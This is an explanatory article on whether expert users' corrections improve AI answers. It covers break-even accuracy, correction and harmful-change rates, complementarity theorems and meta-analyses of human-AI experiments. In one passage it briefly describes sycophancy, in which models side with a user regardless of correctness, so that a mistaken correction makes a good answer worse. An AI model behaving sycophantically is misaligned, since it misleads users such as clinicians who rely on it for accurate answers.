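# How users' expert knowledge corrects AI answers, and whether prompting users to question them helps

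## What it means for a user to correct an AI system

AI systems answer questions in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, and some of their answers are wrong. The system may be a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text), or a narrower tool that analyses scans or predicts prices. A person usually reads the answer and decides what to do with it. That person may be a domain expert, meaning a user who knows the field through training or practice. Domain experts can catch mistakes that a layperson would miss and add facts the system lacked, but they can also accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

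Research on these outcomes is older than chatbots. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) traces the main ideas to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote about the harm of relying on machines too much or too little, and Lee and See (2004), who defined appropriate reliance as trust that matches what the machine can do.

### Spotting a falsehood and supplying a fact

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for the dose of an antibiotic for an adult with a chest infection. The answer gives the right drug and the right interval between doses, but each dose is ten times too large. The pharmacist has dispensed this drug for years and sees that the figure is wrong. She also knows that the patient's kidneys have failed, which nobody told the chatbot. Because the kidneys clear this drug from the blood, even the standard dose would build up in this patient.

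The pharmacist can spot a false statement, which anyone could confirm by checking the figure in a dosing handbook. She can also supply private knowledge, meaning information that the user has and the system does not, such as this patient's kidney failure, which no handbook contains. If she fixes only the figure, the answer becomes correct for the question as she typed it but still harms the patient.

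*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in general terms. People and AI systems reach different decisions either because they have different information, which the paper calls information asymmetry, or because they process the same information differently, which it calls capability asymmetry. A radiologist who has talked to the patient has information that a program reading only the X-ray lacks. In one of the paper's experiments, people valuing houses could see a photograph, while the AI model worked from a table of figures. The AI can also have the advantage in either information or capability, and the chatbot may warn about a drug interaction that the pharmacist has never come across.

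As models improve, they should make fewer tenfold errors, so the pharmacist will probably have fewer to find. But someone will still need to supply facts about the patient, such as the condition of the kidneys, even if a better model may well prompt for them.

### Override or conversation

Once the pharmacist sees the problem, she can override the chatbot's answer or correct it. An override is a final decision that departs from the system's answer, as when she writes her own dose on the order. A correction is a statement in the conversation that the answer is wrong or incomplete, with or without the reason. For example, she might type that the dose is ten times too high and that the patient has kidney failure, then wait for a new answer.

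Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that when a person only chooses whether to rely on a system, the result must be either the person's answer or the system's. When the two exchange information, they can reach an answer that neither had at the start. The pharmacist might get a dose adjusted for kidney failure that the chatbot would not have offered unprompted and that she could not have worked out quickly alone. However, she now depends on how the model reacts. Models also tend to side with the user whether or not the user is right, which is called sycophancy, so a mistaken correction can make a good answer worse.

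Most experiments on reliance have studied something closer to the override. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of them. In 20, participants gave their own answer, saw the system's advice, and then made a final decision without arguing with the system. The participants were lay people or online crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, which seriously limits what we can learn from them about pharmacists.

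### From noticing to uptake

Whichever route the pharmacist takes, the correction can fail at any step. She has to notice that something is wrong, judge that she is right and the system wrong, and then say so or act on it. If she corrects the system in the conversation, the model also has to use what she said.

Noticing an error depends partly on effort. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the work of checking against what is at stake, taking more care over an email to their boss than over the mood of a tweet. But effort does not help when the user shares the system's mistake. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may agree because both rest on the same literature. If the pharmacist learned her dose from an outdated handbook, and the model learned from text that copied the handbook, the wrong dose will look normal to her.

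Private knowledge poses a different difficulty because the answer may not look wrong. The pharmacist has to realise that the chatbot could not have taken the patient's kidneys into account. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, treat as an open question whether users know they have such knowledge and recognise that the system lacks it.

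An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that users can know an AI model lacks information they have, and still make less use of that information after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers asked 752 people to play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and were told that the model did not have it. Each time, participants decided, read the model's recommendation and decided again. The extra rating raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the recommendation, and by 15.0 points among those who also read the model's reasoning at length. Those who read the reasoning also sided with the model more often. The loss is modest next to the gain, and the hiring task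 was artificial. Chen and colleagues think that real experts might resist the effect, or might suffer more from it if the reasoning used the jargon of their field.

Users can also overrate their own competence. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that this illusion can get in the way of appropriate reliance on the system. Users need a sense of when their own confidence is warranted, and in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make this central to their account. They propose testing for it by looking only at the cases where a person sided with their own view against the system's. The system should have been wrong in more than half of those cases.

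In 440 cases, radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI system kept their own reading when the system disagreed. The system was right in 238 of those cases and wrong in 202, so the radiologists would have done better to accept its readings. Endoscopists judging video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool did much better, rejecting its answer correctly 954 times and incorrectly 251 times. Both groups were trained specialists, so expertise in the field does not by itself guarantee good judgement about when to overrule an AI system.

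The user then has to say or do something. Some expert knowledge is hard to put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is deteriorating but be unable to type anything definite. Users can also state plain facts too vaguely. If the pharmacist writes "poor kidneys" when the dose depends on how poor they are, the model doesn't have enough detail to calculate it. She can override the answer without explaining why, but then she must work out the right dose herself.

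Unlike an override, a correction also requires the model to revise its answer. When the pharmacist tries to correct the dose, the model may repeat the old figure. It may fix the tenfold error but leave kidney function out of the calculation, or adjust the dose for kidney function but introduce a new mistake.

A correction can often fail even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole correction then succeeds about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

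### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting a system's answer when it is right. Campagner and colleagues sort cases by whether the person's first judgement, the system's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. On a yes-or-no question, the person and the system start out disagreeing in four of them, and in those four the person's choice settles the result:

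| Person's first judgement | System's answer | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person overrode an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted help |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

Studies treat the remaining combinations differently. Raees and Papangelis found that the traditional method counts any acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts only cases where people who were right at first adopted wrong advice, and puts the rate at 1.7 percent. A study using the broader definition could report a much higher rate for the same behaviour. Overreliance rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both define overreliance the same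 way.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it independently. It is one cause of overreliance, but either can occur without the other. A pharmacist who never checks a chatbot's doses shows automation bias, but has not yet overrelied if all the doses have been correct. A colleague who carefully checks a wrong dose and still convinces herself it is right has overrelied without automation bias.

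All these measures judge users by outcomes, which can be unfair. Suppose the pharmacist accepts an answer about a rare drug from a system that is nearly always right on such questions, but this time it is wrong. The usual measures would count this as overreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues for judging the user's strategy instead, so that relying on the system is appropriate if one could expect it to outperform the person, whatever the outcome. That seems a fairer way to judge a pharmacist. Researchers still mostly measure outcomes, which are what affect the patient.

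### Two bars for success

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two standards for judging a person and an AI system working together. The pair achieves human augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It achieves human-AI synergy, which many other authors call complementarity, if it does better than both the person alone and the system alone. If the pharmacist and the chatbot together make fewer mistakes than the pharmacist alone, they meet the first standard, but they meet the second only if they also make fewer mistakes than the chatbot alone.

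The second standard is never easier to meet, since the better of the two is at least as good as the person. Where the person is the stronger party the standards coincide, and where the system is stronger they come apart. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same kind of set-up for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
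| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the system's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the system alone was still more accurate. With the birds, people and the system together were more accurate than either alone. The average result is closer to the hotel pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever of the two did better alone.

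The lower bar is sometimes the right one. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve every dose, the chatbot cannot work alone, so the hospital needs to know whether the pharmacist does better with it or without it. Private knowledge also changes the comparison, because a system that lacks a decisive fact is easier to outperform. In their hiring task, Chen and colleagues deliberately set the weights so that the model would do better than people who lacked the personality rating but worse than people who had it.

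Ferrario and colleagues note that even the higher standard, complementarity, is relative, so a person and a system that both perform poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. Researchers can establish it only once they know the right answers, and the usual measure ignores the time and attention the gain required. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) observes that the same gain in accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without correcting anything.

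### Three questions for the evidence

To find out whether users can correct errors and fill gaps in AI answers, researchers have shown doctors and other professionals wrong answers and counted how many they caught. Tests of models show how the models respond when a user speaks up.

The hotel reviews and the birds suggest that the pair does well when the person is good at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a second condition from a mathematical model, in which the pair can outperform both the person and the system working alone only while the system is strong enough to help but not yet strong enough to replace the person.

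Encouraging users to question answers may not improve the results, even if users can catch errors. A pharmacist using a chatbot would see a prompt to be sceptical whether the dose it gave was right or wrong, so she might reject a correct dose or persuade the chatbot to change it. The more accurate the system is, the more correct answers there are to lose. Above a certain level of accuracy, the break-even point, questioning does more harm than good.

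## The theory of when human corrections help

### The break-even rule

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 dosing questions and a pharmacist reviews every answer. Let a be the chatbot's initial accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right before she looks at them. She puts right a share c of the wrong answers (the correction rate) and turns wrong a share k of the right ones (the harmful change rate). A fraction 1 − a of the answers start out wrong, so her review adds (1 − a)c to the accuracy. A fraction a start out right, so it also takes away ak. The overall change is

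(1 − a)c − ak

This is above zero when c is greater than a(c + k), so review raises accuracy only if a is below the break-even accuracy, c/(c + k). If the pharmacist fixes 50 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones, the break-even accuracy is 0.50/0.55, or about 91 percent.

| Initial accuracy | Wrong answers put right | Right answers turned wrong | Net change per 100 answers |
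|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | +6 |
| 91% | 4.5 of 9 | 4.55 of 91 | about 0 |
| 95% | 2.5 of 5 | 4.75 of 95 | −2.25 |

The pharmacist's skill is the same in every row. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, her corrections make the answers worse overall because there are few errors to fix and many right answers she could change to wrong ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, stated this rule for language models whose answers a user challenges without giving a reason. The derivation doesn't depend on who reviews the answer, so the same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for AI systems that repair their own answers to financial questions. It scores each fact that a complete answer needs, which suits answers that are partly right. Repair helps only if the share of missing or wrong facts is at least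 k/(c + k), which is about 9 percent at the pharmacist's rates.

At a given accuracy, whether review helps depends only on the ratio of c, the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, to k, the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. The ratio must be larger than the number of right answers for every wrong one, which is 4 at 80 percent accuracy, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. If a system is 99 percent accurate and a reviewer corrects half its errors, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

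The rule counts every answer equally, but a hospital would not, because a tenfold overdose can kill while a needless change to a correct dose may do little harm. If fixing one error is worth as much as avoiding harmful changes to ten right answers, c is multiplied by ten and the pharmacist's break-even accuracy rises from 91 to 99 percent.

### What makes up the two rates

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The correction rate is the chance of flagging a wrong answer multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. The harmful change rate is the chance of flagging a right answer multiplied by the chance that the revision makes it wrong. A pharmacist who flags 60 percent of wrong doses and repairs five in six of those has a correction rate of 50 percent.

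A more suspicious reviewer will probably flag more right answers as well as more wrong ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports this pattern with language models as the reviewers. A model that reviewed its own answers caught more errors than a reviewer from a different model family, but it also rejected 35 percent of the right answers and brought no significant gain. Only the reviewer from the other family produced a significant improvement.

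The self-reviewing model did little damage only because it usually kept its answer after a false alarm. It changed 3 of the 18 right answers that it had wrongly rejected, and all 3 became wrong. A person's false alarms may likewise cause more errors when a chatbot changes its answers easily.

Campagner and colleagues published counts for seven clinical studies, from which both rates can be calculated for human reviewers. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The table treats the system's answer as the initial one and the doctor's final decision as the result of the review.

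| Study | c | k | Break-even accuracy | System alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 66% | 20% | 77% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 29% | 17% | 62% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 49% | 16% | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| Small bowel lesions | 39% | 10% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 63% | 10% | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 86% | 11% | 89% | 78% | 88% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 42% | 5% | 88% | 73% | 80% |

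The final decisions were more accurate than the system in the three studies where its accuracy was below break-even. This doesn't test the rule, which is true by arithmetic. The rates at which experts fixed errors and overturned right answers are more informative. The radiologists reading knee scans fixed two thirds of their system's errors, while the endoscopists fixed 42 percent on the bowel videos. But the radiologists also overturned one right answer in five, compared with about one in 18 for the endoscopists. The radiologists' final decisions were less accurate than their system, and the endoscopists' were more accurate than theirs.

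Campagner and colleagues' own test is that most overrides should fall on wrong answers. If the person never changes an answer on which they and the system agree, this test is equivalent to the break-even rule, expressed in numbers of cases. Campagner and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, passing the test is necessary and sufficient for complementarity whenever the system is more accurate than the person.

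In all four studies where the doctors failed to beat the system, the system was more accurate than they were. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. The correction rates only partly fit this explanation, since the radiologists reading knee scans were quite willing to correct the system.

### How the rates can change

Both rates may change as systems improve. The errors that remain may be subtler, which would lower c. Users who have often seen a system be right may stop second-guessing it, which would lower k, but they may also stop checking, which would lower c. Models may also get better at using users' objections. In Lee's tests, allowing longer replies raised c by up to 31 percentage points.

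Suppose the chatbot's accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent while the pharmacist's correction rate falls from 50 to 20 percent. If k stays at 5 percent, the break-even accuracy drops to 80 percent, and her review leaves almost 4 fewer right answers in every 100. If k falls to 1 percent, the break-even accuracy is just above 95 percent, and her review still improves accuracy slightly. The 91 percent break-even accuracy in the first example therefore doesn't apply to every system, and anyone applying the rule to a new one has to measure both rates again.

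Accuracy also varies by type of question. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time overall might be right only 60 percent of the time on rare drugs. At the original rates, with review correcting 50 percent of wrong answers and spoiling 5 percent of right ones, reviewing those answers would add 17 correct answers per 100. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of language models on materials science, found that when five models reviewed their own answers, accuracy fell at every level of difficulty, but less on harder questions, where the models had fewer right answers to spoil. It fell by 2.6 percent on easy questions, 1.8 percent on medium ones and 1.1 percent on hard ones.

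### Being better at different cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, built a mathematical model based on such differences. They sort cases into kinds and give the person and the algorithm separate average errors for each kind. They assume that when the two work together, their combined error on each kind depends only on those two averages and lies between them.

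Complementarity is therefore impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The pair can do no better on any kind of case than the better party does alone, so at best it matches that party's overall result.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate what else is needed with an example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2. In both scenarios below, the doctors give their own view a quarter of the weight for type 1 patients and three quarters for type 2.

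| Scenario | Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild contrast | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sharp contrast | Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| | Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Only the sharp contrast produces complementarity. Complementarity was also possible with the mild contrast, since a doctor who always followed the better party would have been off by 0.43 on average. But these doctors only leaned towards the better party, and the two parties' strengths did not differ enough to make up for that. If the doctors had leaned the wrong way, putting nine tenths of the weight on their own view for type 1 and one tenth for type 2, their average error would have been 0.79, worse than either party alone.

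Donahue and colleagues also give an exact condition for complementarity when the algorithm is better on average. Listening to the doctor then causes a loss equal to the algorithm's average advantage multiplied by the average weight on the doctor's view, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both scenarios. The gain is the covariance between that weight and the doctor's relative strength, which measures how closely doctors rely on themselves in the cases that suit them. The pair achieves complementarity only when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens with the sharp contrast (0.175) but not with the mild one (0.1). A doctor who always gives both views equal weight has a covariance of zero and can never achieve it.

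The doctor and the algorithm can complement each other even when both do worse on the same cases. In another of the paper's examples, both do worse on type 1 patients, and the pair still beats either alone. However, the pair can't achieve complementarity and also improve on the doctor for every type of patient, because the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor at every type. In the example with the sharp contrast, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the algorithm.

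The result still leaves room for complementarity when a pharmacist has private knowledge. Even if a chatbot were better at pharmacology than she is, she would do better on patients whose kidney failure nobody had mentioned to it. If she told it about the kidney failure, her advantage might disappear, but the patient would get the right dose.

The assumption that the joint result lies between the two separate ones is also doubtful because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, an exchange can produce an answer neither party had. Something similar happened in the study of bowel videos, even without any conversation. In 1,371 cases both the endoscopist's first judgement and the system's answer were wrong, and in 245 of them the endoscopist's final decision was right. Perhaps being asked again was enough to make them look harder. But in 173 of the 6,637 cases where both had been right, the endoscopist's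 final decision was wrong.

### Why confidence is not enough

The pharmacist has to recognise the cases in which she should rely on herself. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule based on comparing her confidence with the system's is safe in all circumstances. This includes the obvious rule of overruling the system when her confidence is higher and following it otherwise.

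They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether two drugs interact dangerously, and assume both parties are calibrated. A pharmacist is calibrated if exactly 70 percent of the drug pairs to which she gives a 70 percent chance of danger are dangerous, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Few real people are this well calibrated. Each party working alone answers yes when its probability is above 50 percent. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a single answer, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident party.

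Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, on every set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two parties. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that every reliable strategy is "non-collaborative", meaning that it always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain. There is also a technical exception for probabilities of exactly 50 percent. Any strategy that draws on both parties in other ways will therefore be less accurate than both of them on some set of cases.

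A small example based on the paper's method shows how this can happen. Suppose the pharmacist and the system assess 41 pairs of drugs, and the rule is to trust whichever is more confident.

| Pairs of drugs | Pharmacist's probability of danger | System's probability of danger | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 95% | 100% | Dangerous |
| 2 | 95% | 33% | Safe |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Dangerous |

The pharmacist and the system are both calibrated. She gives 40 pairs a 95 percent chance of being dangerous, and 38 of them are. The system gives three pairs a 33 percent chance, and one of them is. But the system disagrees with her on both of the pairs she gets wrong. She is 95 percent sure those pairs are dangerous and the system is only 67 percent sure they are safe, so the rule follows her. It therefore makes two errors, as she does, while the system alone makes one.

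If we add another 41 pairs in which the pharmacist and the system have swapped places, each alone makes three errors over all 82 pairs, and following the rule produces four.

The proof extends this to every possible rule. Any rule that doesn't always follow the pharmacist must go against her at some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which that combination comes up only when the rule's answer is wrong, and add other cases so that the pharmacist and the system both stay calibrated. In this set the rule does worse than the pharmacist and no better than the system. They then construct a similar set in which it does worse than the system and no better than the pharmacist. When they combine the two sets, the rule does worse than both.

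The example also shows why being 95 percent sure is not enough. Across all the cases in which the pharmacist feels that sure, she is right 95 percent of the time and wrong in one case in 20. The cases in which the system disagrees with her could be exactly the ones she gets wrong. Her chance of being right when it disagrees may therefore be far below 95 percent, and in the table it is zero.

Complete certainty is different because a calibrated pharmacist who is 100 percent sure is never wrong, so no disagreement can make her less likely to be right. The system can therefore decide by default, with the pharmacist overriding it only when she is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the job of catching the other's obvious errors. A tenfold overdose of a familiar drug comes close to such an error. Real pharmacists can feel certain and be wrong, and then the guarantee no longer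 holds.

The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but the two probabilities. A pharmacist who disagrees because she knows about the patient's kidneys has a reason as well as a probability, and Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the details of the case partly so that the theorem would not apply. A record of past disagreements would also help. After seeing a few pairs like the two safe ones in the table, the pharmacist could learn to defer to the system in similar disagreements.

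Independent errors are another way to avoid this problem. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem showing that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more than half the time and they err independently. Peng and colleagues think nobody can count on such independence between a person and an algorithm. They leave open whether their result extends to questions with more than two answers. Their result also depends on how accuracy is measured. If the measure is the squared error of a probability, averaging the person's and the algorithm's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two.

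### When people and systems make the same mistakes

Suppose a pharmacist and a chatbot each answer 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 4 questions, and the pharmacist is right on the other 16 that the chatbot misses. If they share 15 errors, she is right on only 5 of the questions it misses. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave one would reach 96 percent accuracy in the first case and 85 percent in the second, although the pharmacist and the chatbot are each 80 percent accurate in both cases.

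*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates the value of separate evidence with the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A positive result from only one of them means a 6.5 percent chance of disease. If both use separate evidence and both results are positive, the chance is 83 percent. But if the system has only reread the scan that the doctor relied on, its agreement may add almost nothing, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

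The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect. Seeing the system's advice would never hurt a perfectly rational user who knew how far the two sources overlapped, but it can hurt a user who ignores the overlap. In the paper's model, a user who ignores it still benefits from the advice if the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, a weak system makes her decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With a large overlap, she should either decide alone or leave the decision to the system, depending on how good it is. The overlap doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve, because a better model that draws on the same kinds of material will pick up facts familiar and unfamiliar to the user in about the same proportions.

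In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) add another realistic difficulty, that users often don't know how good a model is at the task. In their main setting, a person forecasts a number and is scored by squared error. She knows how her forecasts relate to the truth and to the model's forecasts, but not exactly how the model's forecasts relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when she can use the model in a way guaranteed to beat her own forecast at every level of model quality she considers possible. This is human augmentation, a lower bar than the complementarity in the title.

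If a forecaster knew exactly how good the model was, almost any new information in its forecasts would help her. Without that knowledge, the forecasts are still guaranteed to help if they have at least a minimum positive relationship with the truth and the model's errors are not positively correlated with hers. The correlation matters because a model can correct her only if it tends to be high when she is too low. If both overshoot on the same questions, moving towards the model's forecast makes hers worse.

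Some positive correlation is tolerable. Let δ be the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the model's forecast and the truth, and γ the largest between the two parties' errors. For normally distributed errors, Byun and Wilder prove that she can safely give the model some positive weight exactly when

γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise)

If δ is 0.4 and half of the variance in her forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. If she is more expert and only a quarter is noise, γ must be below 0.1. The limit on shared errors is therefore stricter for a better forecaster.

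Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The correlation was 0.216 when people and models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, so both sets of forecasts fall under the difficult case, in which the correlation is positive.

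The ForecastBench figure may overstate the problem. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions would give an error of 0.25. Forecasts that poor suggest something unusual about the data, and it is hard to know how far the near-perfect correlation would apply to experts working in their own field.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently from people by changing the prompt. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between model and human errors negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments changed it from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own forecasts got worse, and their mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining them with the human forecasts gave an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 with the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for the best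 forecast based on the human predictions alone. The gains are small, but they show that the most accurate model is not always the most useful one to combine with human forecasts.

### What only experiments can settle

None of these results can predict how a particular pharmacist will behave. The break-even rule takes c and k as given, and both may depend on how tired she is, how the system words its answer and whether she expects to find mistakes. Donahue and colleagues show how closely her reliance must follow her strengths, but not whether people can do this. Peng and colleagues assume that she is calibrated. The theory provides several possible explanations for why people with AI advice do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, but it can't establish which explanations apply.

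The theory gives a way to judge a prompt that encourages people to question answers. Such a prompt will probably raise both c, the rate at which people correct wrong answers, and k, the rate at which they spoil right ones. It improves accuracy only if the rise in c divided by the rise in k is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy. If the system is 80 percent accurate, c must rise by more than 4 percentage points for every point that k rises. At 95 percent accuracy, c must rise by more than 19.

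## Laboratory experiments on people working with AI advice

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues compared how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone and how well the two did it together. They started from 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three in enough detail. Those papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 results. The participants included doctors, students and online crowd workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code.

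Scores on such different tasks have no common unit, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People with AI outscored people alone by 0.64, or 6.4 points on that test. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 percent of people without it. But the pair scored 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) below whichever of the two did better alone, or 2.3 points on the same test. Statisticians usually call an effect of this size small, but it means that the researchers would, on average, have got better results by using only the stronger party.

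To do that, they would have to know whether the person or the AI performs better alone, which a hospital can't know if it has never tested its pharmacists and its chatbot separately. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers it slightly may still be worth keeping if she prevents rare but very serious errors.

The benefit to people may be smaller than 0.64, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. They found no such signs when they compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone.

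### Who does better alone

Individual results varied widely around these averages. When people working with AI were compared with whichever of the two did better alone, chance differences in who took part explain only about 2 percent of the variation. Results differed most clearly by whether the person or the AI did better alone.

| Group of results | Pair compared with the better party (g) | 95% confidence interval |
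|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the AI alone did better than people alone, its advice still raised people's performance by 0.74. They remained 0.54 below the AI alone, which suggests that the advice closed a little more than half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the two figures are separate averages.

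Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This fits these numbers, but their analysis didn't test it. The break-even rule would produce part of the pattern even if the explanation were wrong, because a more accurate AI gives people more correct answers to wrongly override. The tasks on which people beat the AI may also have differed in other ways from those on which the AI did better.

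Whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participants. The result for participants is little evidence about whether experts work better with AI, because the comparison mixes up people's expertise with the difficulty of their tasks. An experiment with doctors is likely to use medical cases, while one with crowd workers may use hotel reviews.

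About 85 percent of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose between given options. Examples include spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study. Only 34 results came from creative tasks such as writing text or making images, too few to establish that the pair did better than either party alone, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each answer the whole question, and the person then makes the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to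 chance.

All of these experiments predate current models. The search ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, and research takes time to be published, so probably few of them involved a chatbot. As models improve, AI alone will outperform people alone on more tasks, and on such tasks the pair has tended to do worse than the AI alone. The −0.23 figure comes from the systems of 2020 to 2023 and may no longer hold, although the experiments with generative AI that *AutoAnalysis* pooled in 2026 had a similar average result.

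### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, which first appeared in December 2025, to see whether participants had been able to learn when to trust the AI. They found that most had little opportunity. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case. None randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it.

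Without feedback, a person and an AI working together scored 0.17 below the better of the two alone, while with feedback they scored 0.12 above. Either figure could be due to chance, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference between them tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although only 24 results involved both explanations and feedback. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is.

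They don't dispute the average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but they object to treating it as a measure of what people and AI can achieve together, since most of the experiments gave people no way to improve. They also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who argue that in some experiments on AI advice, even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer.

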